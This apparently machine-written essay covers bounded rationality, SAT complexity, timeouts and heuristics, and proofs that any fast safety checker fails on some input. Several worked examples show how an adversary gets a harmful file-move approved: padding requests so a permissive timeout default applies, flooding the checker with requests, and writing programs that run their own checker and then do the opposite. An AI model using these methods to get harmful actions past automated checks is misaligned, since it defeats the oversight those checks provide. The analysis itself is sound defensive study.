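# Reasoners with limited computation and the inputs that exploit their limits

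## Why logic asks for more computation than a reasoner has

A resource-bounded reasoner is a person, program or other agent with limited time and memory for working out what follows from the things it already accepts. Every real reasoner is resource-bounded. Philosophers study such reasoners because the standard theories of knowledge and rational choice describe agents without these limits. Computer scientists study them because some practical problems, such as whether a conference timetable has a solution or a circuit board's specifications are consistent, are questions of pure logic, and the computation they take can grow very rapidly with the length of the question. A reasoner that cannot finish the work has to stop early, use a less demanding method or fall back on a rule of thumb, and all of these fail on some questions. How much harm the failures do depends a good deal on who picks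 the questions.

### Logical omniscience

Epistemic logic treats "the agent knows that" as an operator on sentences. Its usual semantics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains, uses possible worlds. An agent knows a sentence if the sentence is true in every world the agent considers possible given its information. The agent therefore knows every logical truth, however long and obscure, because logical truths hold in all worlds. It also knows everything that the sentences it knows jointly entail, because those consequences also hold in every world it considers possible. Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for the idealisation that an agent believes or knows everything that follows from what it believes or knows.

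Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* sets out the classic system of this type, noticed the problem, though he did not use the name. He conceded that his axioms fit the actual world only to the extent that people follow up the consequences of what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* reports a common response, which is that the logic describes what an agent could know in principle. This response preserves the formalism but leaves ordinary knowledge without a theory.

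Probability theory has the same feature. Its axioms give every logical truth probability 1, and they make a consequence at least as probable as the statement that entails it. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, points to everyday behaviour that seems to conflict with this. People say that they don't know the 12th digit of pi, and that they are more confident it is above 3 than below (it is 9, counting from the decimal point). They accuse the cashier after miscounting their own change, and they make stupid moves at chess. Schwarz doesn't treat these examples as conclusive, because "credence" is a theoretical term and a theorist may still try to describe the same behaviour in some other way.

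Routine calculations also implicitly rely on the assumption. To update on evidence, a Bayesian needs the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis, and Bloom and Demski point out in *Logical Uncertainty* that this requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. A physicist who has not yet solved a theory's equations cannot tell how well an observation fits the theory. Logic already determines the answer, but nobody has worked it out. Uncertainty of this kind is called logical uncertainty, and finding sensible probabilities for it is a separate problem.

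Idealisation is not a defect in itself, since physicists use frictionless planes successfully. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* defends the perfect reasoner in a similar way, as a standard for rating real reasoners by how closely they approach it. An adult who checks many of her beliefs for consistency is then more rational than a child who checks few. The best-known case against this approach is in the philosopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1981). He started from the fact that we predict each other's behaviour, mostly with success, from beliefs and desires. If a theory of belief required no inferences at all, somebody could believe that rain will break the dam, that it is raining and that he is standing below the dam, and want to live, yet the theory would give no reason to expect him to move. If it required every inference that looks useful, nobody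 would have beliefs, because nobody can make them all. Cherniak concluded that our working standard must lie between these extremes, with a believer making some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that appear useful to him.

Cherniak's example of an inference that people fail to make is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Many people who accepted the axioms of arithmetic had long wanted to know whether the conjecture follows from them, but in 1981 none of them could say. No one took this as a sign that they did not really accept the axioms. Cherniak called this difficulty the "finitary predicament" and argued that even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would still face it.

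Daniel Dennett had already asked what could fix the standard of rationality if it lies anywhere short of perfection. Cherniak answered that the psychology of the particular agent does, since some inferences are easier for it than others, and some beliefs come to mind together while others rarely do. He accepted that this leaves the standard vague. Economists liked to compare the perfectly rational chooser with the ideal gas, but he thought that in many situations a better comparison was phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things give off. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, a response to Cherniak's later book on the subject, framed the dispute more generally by separating idealisations that simplify quantities in a reversible way from irreversible, degenerate ones. Where logical omniscience belongs depends on how fast the gap between a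 real reasoner and a logically omniscient one closes as the real reasoner gets more computing power, which can be calculated.

### Satisfiability and the cost of blind search

Satisfiability, SAT for short, is the question whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Take three variables and the formula

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C).

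The formula is satisfiable, because every bracket is true when A is true, B is false and C is true. Adding the condition that A and B have the same value makes it unsatisfiable. If both are true, the second bracket requires C to be true and the third requires it to be false. If both are false, the first bracket is false.

For beliefs that one can write with "and", "or" and "not", a logically omniscient agent is one that answers every SAT question without using any computation. This is because a set of beliefs is consistent exactly when the formula joining them with "and" is satisfiable, and a statement follows from the set exactly when adding its negation makes the set unsatisfiable.

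The simplest method is to try all the assignments. Three variables have 8 of them, and each further variable doubles the number, so n variables have 2ⁿ. A machine that tests a billion assignments a second would need about 36 years to try the roughly 1.15 × 10¹⁸ assignments for 60 variables. A machine a thousand times faster could handle about ten more variables in the same time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Cherniak's calculation for a person with 140 logically independent beliefs. A full check for consistency would cover about 1.4 × 10⁴² items and take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The entry describes the items as pairs of beliefs, which must be a slip, since 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The large number is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of truth assignments.) The comparison with the ideal gas therefore works poorly here, at least for a reasoner that searches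 blindly, because doubling its resources lets it handle only one more variable, while the ideal reasoner can handle any number.

A search doesn't have to check every assignment separately, though. The longer formula above has eight assignments, and two cases were enough to cover them all. Programs for SAT, known as solvers, work the same way on a large scale. They fix one variable, find the values this forces on others, and abandon the branch at the first contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists SAT among the problems whose best known methods take exponential time on the worst inputs but run fast on average, or on a large share of the inputs that matter in practice.

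No known method for SAT is fast on all inputs. Complexity theorists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and they write P for the class of yes/no problems that have such a method. SAT belongs to a class called NP, in which a fast method can check a proposed solution. For SAT, this means reading through the formula with a given assignment. Nobody has proved whether P and NP are the same class, but most researchers expect that they differ, in which case no method for SAT is fast on every formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this definition of "fast" is only a rough guide to practice, because it admits a method that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps per symbol and excludes some exponential methods that would finish sooner on any input of realistic size. For first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some", Church and Turing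 proved in the 1930s that no program can decide which formulas are valid, even with unlimited time.

Some logicians have tried to build the effort of reasoning into logic itself. Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets replace "the agent knows this" with "the agent knows this on the basis of that evidence". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whenever such a statement is derivable in their systems, a proof of the known sentence can be found in time polynomial in the combined size of the sentence and the evidence. *Logic and bounded rationality*, a research programme at the LUCI Lab in Milan, instead ranks inferences by how deeply an agent has to nest its suppositions ("suppose both are true; now suppose further that...") and arranges a series of weaker logics that approximate the full one. This ranking would give Dennett a sharper line than Cherniak could offer, although the inferences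 that people find hard need not follow it.

### Budgets and answers

A reasoner's budget is the amount of computation it may use on one question, measured in steps, seconds or tokens (the word fragments a language model writes in). A reasoner abstains when it says "don't know" instead of yes or no. It is sound if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain, and complete if it answers yes or no to every question of the kind at issue.

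Blind search without a time limit is sound and complete for SAT. If it checks a billion assignments a second and abstains after one hour, it is still sound, but it can guarantee an answer only for formulas of up to 41 variables. A second hour raises that limit to 42. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always abstains is sound because it never gives a wrong answer, and one that tosses a coin is complete because it always gives an answer.

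### A permission checker

Suppose a company uses a program to handle requests to move files. The program combines each request's conditions, the company's rules, and a list of forbidden results into one formula. It then searches for an assignment of values to the formula's variables under which the request leads to a forbidden result. If it finds one, it refuses the request. If it proves that none exists, it allows the request. If it runs out of computation before doing either, it still has to decide how to handle the request.

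Suppose a clerk asks to copy a folder to a shared drive, on the condition that only archived files are copied. The forbidden result is a payroll file on the drive while the drive is open to outsiders. A company rule closes the drive to outsiders whenever it holds an archived payroll file. For any copied file, there are three true-or-false variables: whether it is archived, whether it is a payroll file, and whether outsiders can open the drive. The forbidden result requires the last two to be true. The clerk's condition makes the first true as well, and the rule excludes that combination. None of the eight possible assignments produces the forbidden result while satisfying both the condition and the rule, so the checker allows the request. Without the clerk's condition, an unarchived payroll file could be on an open drive without breaking the rule, so the checker would refuse.

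The two answers take different amounts of work to justify. The checker can justify the refusal by showing the harmful case, which anyone can confirm quickly, but to justify the permission it has to account for every possible assignment, either one by one or with an argument that covers many at once.

On longer requests, the checker's performance depends on which ones it receives. The worst input of a given size is the one on which the checker takes the most steps. The usual measure of a method's running time, worst-case complexity, is the number of steps the method takes on the worst input of each size. A good worst-case bound holds no matter who sends the input. Euclid's method for finding whether two numbers have a common factor has such a bound, about five divisions for each decimal digit, so nobody can pick a pair of numbers that makes it slow. SAT has no comparable guarantee.

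A typical input is one drawn from some population, such as the requests that the company's staff send in an ordinary month or formulas that a computer generates at random. The good record of SAT solvers comes largely from typical inputs. It depends on both the solvers and the population, so it may not hold when the population changes.

An adversarial input comes from someone who wants the checker to fail. It cannot be worse than the worst input of its size, but it may look nothing like a typical one, and in that case testing the checker on last year's requests would reveal little about how it handles the adversarial input. How close the sender gets to the worst input depends on what he knows about the checker, how many attempts he has and how much computation he can use to search. He also writes the conditions, so he can influence how many variables there are and how they interlock. If he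 raises the number of variables to 60, a checker that searches blindly for an hour will have tried about three in every million possible assignments.

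## Timeouts, approximations and heuristics

An hour after receiving the request with 60 variables, the permission checker still has no answer, and the company must either copy the files or leave them where they are. A reasoner can stop and act without an answer, switch to a faster method whose error it can describe, or follow a rule of thumb. Real programs combine these methods. A chess program, for example, looks a limited number of moves ahead, scores the resulting positions by rules of thumb, and moves before its time runs out. Each method relies on an assumption about the inputs, so a person who chooses the inputs can look for one that violates the assumption.

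### Timeouts

A timeout stops a computation when its budget runs out, and if there is no answer by then, the agent carries out a default action. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) describe a system with a deadline of s seconds. If a valid answer takes L seconds, the system carries it out when L ≤ s and carries out the default otherwise. Because the default is the same for every input, anyone who can make L exceed s knows what the system will do.

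Suppose the checker searches blindly for an hour and has a permissive default, so it allows any request it hasn't settled by then. An employee wants to move a payroll file to a drive that outsiders can open. Without the clerk's condition about archived files, one of the eight assignments to the three original variables is harmful, and the checker would find it within eight tries. To hide it, the employee adds 57 conditions about the folder's labels ("it has a red label", "it has no blue label"), each with its own variable. Exactly one of the 2⁶⁰ assignments now meets all the conditions and leads to the forbidden result. The checker can try only a tiny fraction of them in an hour, so it almost certainly misses the harmful one and allows the request.

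The padding works only if the 57 new variables affect the outcome. Otherwise, an eighth of all assignments would be harmful, and a checker that tried them in random order would soon find one. Conditions as simple as these defeat only blind search. A SAT solver would fix all 57 variables in one pass and then find the harm, so the employee needs interlocking conditions to delay a solver.

With a restrictive default, the checker refuses any request it can't settle in time. This blocks the employee's request, but it also blocks a lot of legitimate work. The checker can clear requests with up to 41 variables in an hour, so it refuses every request with 42 or more, whether harmful or harmless. The company could get the same result for these larger requests by counting their variables. Someone who wants to disrupt the company only has to make other people's requests longer, perhaps by getting a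 rule with many exceptions into the rulebook. Which default does less damage depends on how much harm comes from wrongly allowing or wrongly refusing a request, and on who sends the requests.

When the budget is in seconds, the outcome also depends on what else the machine is doing. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on one graphics processor with a 45-second deadline. When eight requests arrived at once, 79.2% of the answers that involved step-by-step reasoning met the deadline. With 56 requests, only 1.4% did, although the machine produced three times as much text per second. Someone who wants the default to apply could therefore send many requests at once instead of writing a difficult one.

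A timeout can cut off the more valuable answers even without an adversary, although people who accept timeouts often assume that slow inputs matter no more than quick ones. In the main experiment in *Late but Valuable*, Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, had to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples after a few noisy measurements, and a late answer meant automatic rejection. Accepting a good sample earned about 1 point and accepting a bad one lost about 1. The researchers had specified all the probabilities, so they could calculate what each answer was worth. Over 1,200 decisions with a limit of 2.1 seconds, 45% of the answers from the model's reasoning mode arrived on time. These improved on automatic rejection by 0.05 points on average, while the late ones would have improved on it by 0.25. The model had not reasoned at all for 96% of the answers that arrived on time.

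The usual way to estimate the benefit of a system with a deadline is to multiply the share of answers that arrive in time by the average value of an answer. If t is the punctual share, this overestimates the benefit by

t × (1 − t) × (average value of late answers − average value of punctual answers).

Here it would predict 0.073 points per decision, but the system delivered 0.023. Comparing only similar decisions with each other reduced the prediction to 0.047, still about twice the true figure. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, the late answers were again worth about three times as much as the punctual ones. The tasks were artificial and this part of the study used one model, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. The results do show that slow decisions can also be the more important ones even when nobody has arranged it, and an adversary would choose inputs that are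 both slow and important.

### Approximations

In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Eric Horvitz used "approximation" for a method with a well-defined margin of error and "heuristic" for one whose performance is uncertain. He added that a heuristic can become an approximation when someone analyses it well enough.

Many approximations are anytime algorithms, which produce a usable answer early and improve it for as long as they run. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian cite Dean and Boddy for the term and give the example of a game program that searches deeper and deeper and, if time runs out, plays the best move it has found so far. They describe such an algorithm by its performance profile, the quality of its answer as a function of when it is interrupted.

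In their example, an agent has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. An interruption is equally likely at any moment in the next ten seconds. If the agent runs the procedures in that order, it has no answer for 2 seconds, an answer of quality 0.2 for the next 5, and one of quality 0.5 for the last 3, for an average of 0.25. If it runs only the best procedure, it has no answer for 7 seconds and averages 0.21, so a poor answer is worth having early when the agent might have to act soon.

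Horvitz complained that research on algorithms usually treats a result as useful if the algorithm finishes and worthless if it doesn't. Yes-or-no questions are hard to treat any other way. Suppose, for example, that the permission checker draws assignments at random and estimates the share that are harmful. If a billion draws turn up no harmful case, the share is below about three in a billion, with 95% confidence. That bound is valid for every formula, no matter who wrote it, because the checker makes the random draws itself. But the company needs to know whether the share is zero. With 60 variables, three in a billion is more than three billion assignments, and the employee's request had just one harmful assignment. Sampling is suitable when a nearly correct estimate leads to a nearly correct decision, and the employee wrote a request that doesn't meet that condition.

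Logicians have also developed approximations that limit the reasoning rather than the running time. Depth-bounded Boolean logics cap how deeply suppositions can be nested, which is the LUCI Lab's measure of how hard an inference is. In the definition given by Baldi and D'Asaro (2025) in *Non-Monotonic Bounded Reasoners*, an agent at depth 0 may use only what it has been told, for example by inferring B from "A or B" and "not A". A conclusion follows at depth k + 1 if, for some variable, it follows at depth k both from supposing the variable true and from supposing it false. The clerk's request to copy archived files needs only depth 0, because the condition and the company's rule together exclude an archived payroll file on an open drive. A proof that "A or B", "not A or C", "not B or not C" and "A and B have the same value" cannot all be true needs depth 1, because nothing follows until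 the agent supposes a value for one of the variables.

Many people run into this limit in the following puzzle. Anne, who is blonde, is looking at Martha, and Martha is looking at Jane, who is not blonde. Is a blonde child looking at a child who isn't blonde? The answer is yes, because if Martha is blonde, she is looking at Jane, and if she isn't, Anne is looking at her. Reaching this answer takes one supposition about Martha's hair. According to Baldi and D'Asaro, about 80% of the people in an earlier study answered that it "cannot be determined". A depth-0 reasoner would also fail to determine the answer, because it can't make that supposition.

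Baldi and D'Asaro then removed that option and gave 63 people one minute to answer yes or no. Forty of them (63.5%) wrongly answered no. Their explanation is that people who fail to find a blonde child looking at a child who isn't blonde conclude that there is none, just as a traveller who finds no train from Lecce to Verona in the timetable concludes that there isn't one. A permissive default relies on the same inference, from "no harm found" to "no harm". The evidence is thin, since the result is barely distinguishable from chance (p = 0.044) and doesn't show how much the time limit contributed.

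The depth-bounded logics themselves avoid this mistake by leaving a conclusion open when they cannot derive it. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) uses these logics to define degrees of belief that approach ordinary probabilities as the depth grows, and it counts as an advantage that missing information about an event never becomes information against it.

For any fixed depth, the time needed grows only as a power of the input's length, but the power rises with the depth. For a closely related logic, *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief* (2017) proves a bound proportional to 2ᵏ × nᵏ⁺², where k is the depth and n is the combined length of the agent's knowledge and the question. With n = 1,000, a billion steps a second and no constant factors, the bound is 2 seconds at depth 1, a little over an hour at depth 2 and about three months at depth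 3. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (2018) shows that if the depth can vary with the question, the problem becomes at least as hard as evaluating formulas that alternate "for every truth value" with "for some truth value", which most researchers believe to be harder than SAT. A reasoner that can't split on every variable has to work out which few splits will help most.

Klassen's *Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics* (2015) builds a logic with levels of belief on the same idea. Level k contains what an agent could conclude with at most k nested suppositions. Klassen proves that the levels are sound, that each includes the one below, and that every logical consequence of a finite body of information appears at some level. These logics assume that the conclusions an agent needs are shallow. If a harmless request needs one more supposition than the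 checker allows, the checker abstains and the default applies.

A question's depth depends partly on how it is written. Klassen cites work by Lynce and Ouaknine, who in 2006 translated Sudoku puzzles with 17 given numbers into logical formulas. Following forced values was enough to solve about half of the puzzles when the formulas included some redundant conditions, such as that each number appears at least once in each row, but it solved none without those conditions, although the puzzles were logically the same. A sender who writes his own conditions could therefore make the same question deeper by omitting the redundant ones that would have helped.

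### Heuristics

A heuristic is a rule that usually works on the inputs it was made for but has no guarantee on others, so using one assumes that new inputs resemble the old ones. *Late but Valuable* contains two simple examples. One rule accepts a laboratory sample if its latest quality reading is at least 0.8, and the other applies the same threshold to the average reading. Both rules choose the better action in 79.6% of randomly generated cases, only one does in 17.9%, and neither does in 2.5%.

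Those rules work well for a laboratory that takes its samples as they come. But Barazandeh and colleagues needed difficult cases to compare four language models, so they selected 160 on which both rules fail. Only 2.5% of random cases meet that condition, so finding 160 takes about 6,400. On these hard cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, answering without reasoning first, chose the better of two actions only 17% to 28% of the time. This is worse than chance and suggests that they were relying on the same kind of surface cue as the rules. Claude Opus 5.5, which did reason first, was right in 88% of the hard cases, but its median response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy cases to 7.8 on hard ones. With a limit of 2.1 seconds, that reasoning came too late, and no model delivered more than about a tenth of the value that exact calculation would have given.

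Treating pieces of evidence as independent is an older heuristic, which Horvitz found in many early programs for medical diagnosis. It saves much computation because the program doesn't have to represent how the findings depend on one another. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a disease, and a certain finding is ten times as common among the sick as among the healthy. A report of the finding raises the probability of disease from 1% to about 9%. A program that treats reports as independent will raise it to 50% after a second report and 91% after a third, even if both are copies of the first. Horvitz accepted that such examples are easy to construct, but pointed out that for many real problems nobody had measured the assumption's drawbacks or benefits. This is a fair defence as long as the evidence comes from patients rather than from someone with an interest in the diagnosis.

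### Deciding how long to think

None of these methods determines how much effort to spend on a question. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating, and called this "type II" rationality. Horvitz applied the idea to a computer that monitors a patient in intensive care and has to decide whether to start a costly treatment. Its estimate of the probability that the patient has the condition becomes more precise the longer it computes. But the patient is struggling to breathe, so an answer is worth less the later it comes. The net value rises and then falls, and the computer should stop at the peak even though its estimate is still improving. If the patient gets worse, the peak comes earlier, and a cruder method that improves quickly at the start can be better than a more precise one. In an extreme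 emergency, a stored rule that needs almost no computation may be best.

In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a general account of the value of computation. As *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) summarises it, a computation is worth doing if its expected contribution to later decisions justifies the resources it uses. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which an agent looks one step ahead and keeps thinking while the expected improvement from the next unit of thought outweighs the resources that unit uses. On this account, a computation that can't change what the agent does has no value.

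The rule is circular, because estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. Russell and Subramanian remark that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem. The agent also needs beliefs about how its own methods will perform. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) discuss an agent that is asked whether a number is prime. It wins $1,000 if it is right, loses $1,000 if it is wrong, and gets $1 if it passes. A sensible agent might run a quick method that is usually right, and pass if no answer comes soon. To judge this plan, it needs probabilities for how long the method will take and how often it errs, even though arithmetic already determines both for any given number.

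Halpern and his co-authors also point out that if the agent could pick the best program for a number it had already seen, the best would be one that simply prints "prime" or one that simply prints "not prime", without calculating anything. One of those two programs is always right for a given number, but the agent doesn't know which. It makes more sense to choose a program before seeing the number, based on how well it does across all the numbers that might come.

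Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality does this for agents in general. Fix a machine, and let p(E) be the probability of facing situation E. The value of a program l is then

V(l) = Σ p(E) × V(l, E),

where V(l, E) is what the program achieves in that situation on that machine, with all its delays. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run has a higher value. A personal computer can't play perfect chess within tournament time, but of all the programs that fit in its memory at least one has the best expected score, so the standard is one that some program can meet.

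Their worked example is a machine that sorts letters by postcode. It scores 1 for a correctly sorted letter and 0 for a missorted one. It can also send a letter to the reject bin, which takes no time and so is the default when the next letter is about to arrive. They simulated a choice among 40 recognition networks, where slower networks were more accurate. When letters arrived at around six a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

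All this is relative to p(E). In the letter-sorting model, each letter is drawn at random from a fixed population that does not react to the machine. A program that always misreads one rare style of handwriting may still be bounded-optimal, because that style barely affects the average, but someone who discovers the flaw can address all their letters in that style. Russell and Subramanian also define a worst-case version of bounded optimality, which judges a program by its lowest value over all situations of a given complexity and allows it a machine that is faster by some constant factor. For ordinary computational problems, they show that this is equivalent to having the best possible worst-case running time, up to a constant factor.

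### An agent that stops after four seconds

Suppose a right answer is worth 10, the default is worth 6 and each second of thought subtracts 1. The agent believes that it can solve 90% of inputs, with a 50% chance of finding the answer in each second, and that it will never solve the other 10%. A right answer is worth 4 more than the default, so if p is the probability that the current input is solvable, another second of thought has an expected gain of p × 0.5 × 4, or 2p. This makes up for the 1 lost as long as p is at least 50%.

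Every second without an answer is evidence that the agent will never solve the input. After n such seconds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent will eventually solve it as p = 9 / (9 + 2ⁿ).

| Seconds without an answer | Probability that the input is solvable | Expected gain from the next second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.80 |
| 1 | 82% | 1.64 |
| 2 | 69% | 1.38 |
| 3 | 53% | 1.06 |
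| 4 | 36% | 0.72 |

The agent therefore computes for a fourth second but not a fifth. On average it earns 7.29 per input, compared with 6 if it always took the default immediately. It times out on about 16% of inputs and would have solved roughly a third of those with more time.

Looking only one second ahead is not always enough. *Learning When to Think* (2026) proves that stopping is optimal only if no way of continuing, for any number of steps, is better. A method that never answers in its first second and always answers in its second would fail the one-step test, although running it for two seconds gains 4 for a time penalty of 2. The one-step rule gives the right result in the present example because each second without an answer makes the next one less valuable.

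The agent's growing pessimism has a counterpart in the theory of computation. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, by Calude and Stay, considers a small machine with eight possible programs, six of which eventually stop. A program picked at random therefore has a 75% chance of stopping. If it is still running after 5 steps, the chance is 67%, after 14 steps it is 50%, and after 17 it is zero. For programs of any given length, there is a time after which those still running will never stop, but no general method can compute it. Calude and Stay show that if one assumes a probability distribution over running times, one can compute a time after which the chance of stopping is as small as one likes. This guarantee does not cover an input chosen by an adversary, because such an input is not drawn from that distribution.

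Someone who knows the agent's numbers can trigger the default with any input that takes more than four seconds, even a solvable one. If the default is to allow, he can attach a harmful request to that input. The agent valued the default at 6 because most ordinary requests are harmless, but that average doesn't apply to a request he chose for its harm. Raising the limit to ten seconds offers limited protection, because he then needs an input that takes eleven, and it lowers the agent's average on ordinary inputs from 7.29 to 6.80.

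An input that does no harm itself can still change how the agent treats inputs from other people. Suppose the agent revises its beliefs from experience, and somebody sends it so many slow inputs that it comes to believe half of the inputs it receives are ones it will never solve. The first second of thought is then barely worth the time and the next is not, so the agent stops after one. Half of the solvable inputs from honest senders now end in the default, up from one in sixteen.

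## Why every fast checker fails on some input

To get past an agent that stops thinking after four seconds, someone needs an input that takes five. When the inputs are programs, a person who has the checker's code can write such an input directly, so the agent's owner can't rely on nobody finding one. Suppose a company lets its staff submit small programs that move files. The machine stops each program after T steps, and the program must not open the payroll drive to outsiders before then. The checker reads each program and either allows or refuses it.

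Running the program for T steps on an isolated copy of the system always gives the right answer. The company would prefer a checker that reads the program's text and answers sooner. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in the preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no such checker can be right about every program. For at least one program, a checker that never errs takes about as long as running the program for the full T steps.

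### A program that runs its own checker

Let T be a million steps, and suppose the checker always answers "allow" or "refuse". An employee writes a program that assembles a copy of its own text and runs the checker on that copy. The program opens the drive if the checker answers "allow" and stops without touching anything if the checker answers "refuse". Everything apart from the checker's run takes 100 steps.

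Suppose the checker needs 400,000 steps on this text. If it answers "allow", the program opens the drive at about step 400,100, well inside the limit, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "refuse", the program stops without doing any harm, so that answer is wrong too. The company gets the same verdict as the program because both run the same computation on the same text. The checker can be right only if its verdict comes too late for the program to use. If it takes more than 999,900 steps, the machine stops the program before it can open the drive, and "allow" is correct.

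A program can construct its own text, usually by storing a template with a gap in it and filling the gap with the template itself. This avoids storing a full copy, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a method like this works in every general-purpose programming language.

In the general case, the program may need several steps to imitate one step of the checker. Call that number c. Let t be the time the checker takes on this program, ℓ the length of the text it reads, and c₀ the few steps the program needs to act on the verdict. A checker that is always right must satisfy

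c × (t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀.

If the program can run the checker at full speed, c is 1 and the checker must use nearly the whole budget. If imitating the checker takes ten times as long as running it, the checker must use about a tenth of the budget. On the standard model of an ordinary computer, c does not grow with T, so the required work grows in proportion to T. The only part of the program's text that changes is the number T, which takes 20 binary digits for a million and 30 for a billion. Raising T from a million to a billion therefore multiplies the checker's work by about a thousand but adds only ten digits to its input. As T increases, the work eventually exceeds any fixed power of the input's length.

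Every question about a real computer is answerable in principle, because its memory is finite. A program with m bits of memory must stop or repeat an earlier state within 2ᵐ steps, so simulating it for 2ᵐ steps shows everything it will ever do. But Pérez-Acle's argument also applies to this limit of 2ᵐ steps. Ignoring constant factors, an always-correct checker for programs with 60 bits of memory would need 2⁶⁰ steps on the worst program, which is the number of assignments a blind search may have to try for 60 variables. It would also need roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

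The argument goes back to Alan Turing. *Three beliefs that lend illusory legitimacy to Cantor's diagonal argument* quotes the passage from his 1936 paper, in which a machine H uses a supposed checker to test whether other machines print digits for ever or get stuck. Whenever a machine passes, H copies one digit from its output. Eventually H reaches its own description. The checker cannot answer "stuck", because H never gets stuck if the checker works. But if it answers "not stuck", H has to copy a digit of its own output, and its instructions for finding that digit are to find that digit. H then gets stuck, so the checker cannot exist.

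In a letter to *The Computer Journal*, the computer scientist Strachey (1965) published the version in which a program does the opposite of what a checker predicts, looping if the checker predicts that it will terminate and terminating if the checker predicts that it will loop. Turing had explained a proof to him in 1953, but Strachey had forgotten the details. Also in 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used a diagonal argument to prove the time hierarchy theorem: with enough additional time, machines can solve yes-or-no problems that no machine can solve in the original time. Pérez-Acle's budget theorem adapts their method to a checker and the programs it judges.

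The contradiction arises only if a program can finish running the checker that judges it. *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* makes this point about machines more powerful than Turing's, which could judge ordinary machines without contradiction because no ordinary machine could imitate them. A time limit creates the same kind of inequality between ordinary machines. A checker allowed two million steps can judge programs allowed one million, but then it is no faster than the isolated test run.

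### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

A checker that is allowed to abstain can be both fast and sound. It abstains on the employee's program instead of making an error. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) show in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that such a checker must abstain on some questions that people can answer easily.

They call a sound system "accurate". A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may come from a proof or from tests, and it may be mistaken. They call a system a human-level reasoner if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner at once.

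For the version with a time limit, take a program that runs the checker on the question "does this program stop within T steps?" If the answer is "no", the program stops at once. If the answer is anything else, it runs for ever. Someone who assumes that the checker is sound can reason as follows:

1. The program stops only if the checker has answered that it does not stop within T steps.
2. A sound checker gives that answer only if it is true.
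3. So the program does not stop within T steps.

The checker cannot give a correct answer in time about whether the program stops within the limit. If it answered "no" with a few steps to spare, the program would stop before the limit, making the answer false. If it answered "yes", the program would run forever, so that answer would also be false. A sound checker that finishes early must therefore answer "don't know".

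The proof assumes that the checker is sound, so a person who trusts an unsound checker may "prove" something false. The person needs no ability that machines lack. A second checker that takes the soundness of the first as an axiom could print the same three lines immediately, since the program never consults the second checker. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that a sound reasoner misses some facts about itself that an outsider can derive by trusting it. They do not claim that people reason better than machines in general, and they contrast their result with the argument of J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine can. Calling the deficit a failure of "human-level reasoning" makes it sound broader than it is.

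They also consider a checker extended to handle the troublesome program. The extended checker has a troublesome program of its own, which is no harder to write. Pérez-Acle measures this difficulty by program length. Even with unlimited time, any sound method for certifying safe programs fails to certify some safe program about as long as the method's own code. That program searches for a certificate that it is safe and breaks the rule if it finds one. A sound method can therefore never certify it, so it searches forever and never breaks the rule. He built such programs for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters. Each program was 938 to 949 characters longer than its certifier, and none broke the rule in 100,000 steps.

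### Eight checkers and 2.2 million random programs

Pérez-Acle also implemented the budget argument. He wrote eight checkers and a generator that takes a checker's code and produces a program designed to make that checker fail, then tried eight budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole budget was right every time, but it took one step more than the budget. The other seven were wrong every time. One simulated half the budget, and the program generated for it broke the rule three steps after the halfway point. Another simulated only √T steps of a budget of T. Of the remaining five, one searched the program's text for the forbidden operation, one judged programs by their length, one tossed a coin, one allowed every program and one refused every program. The theorem already implied these results, but they confirm that the construction works as described.

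Random programs were much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24, or 2.2 million in all, and only 1.6% broke the safety rule. A checker that allowed everything would have been right about 98.4% of them, so a high average score on such programs is weak evidence that a checker is good. Most violations came early, and the median was between steps 2 and 6 at every length. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4 but 30.2% of those of length 24. At that length, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Over all lengths, a 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

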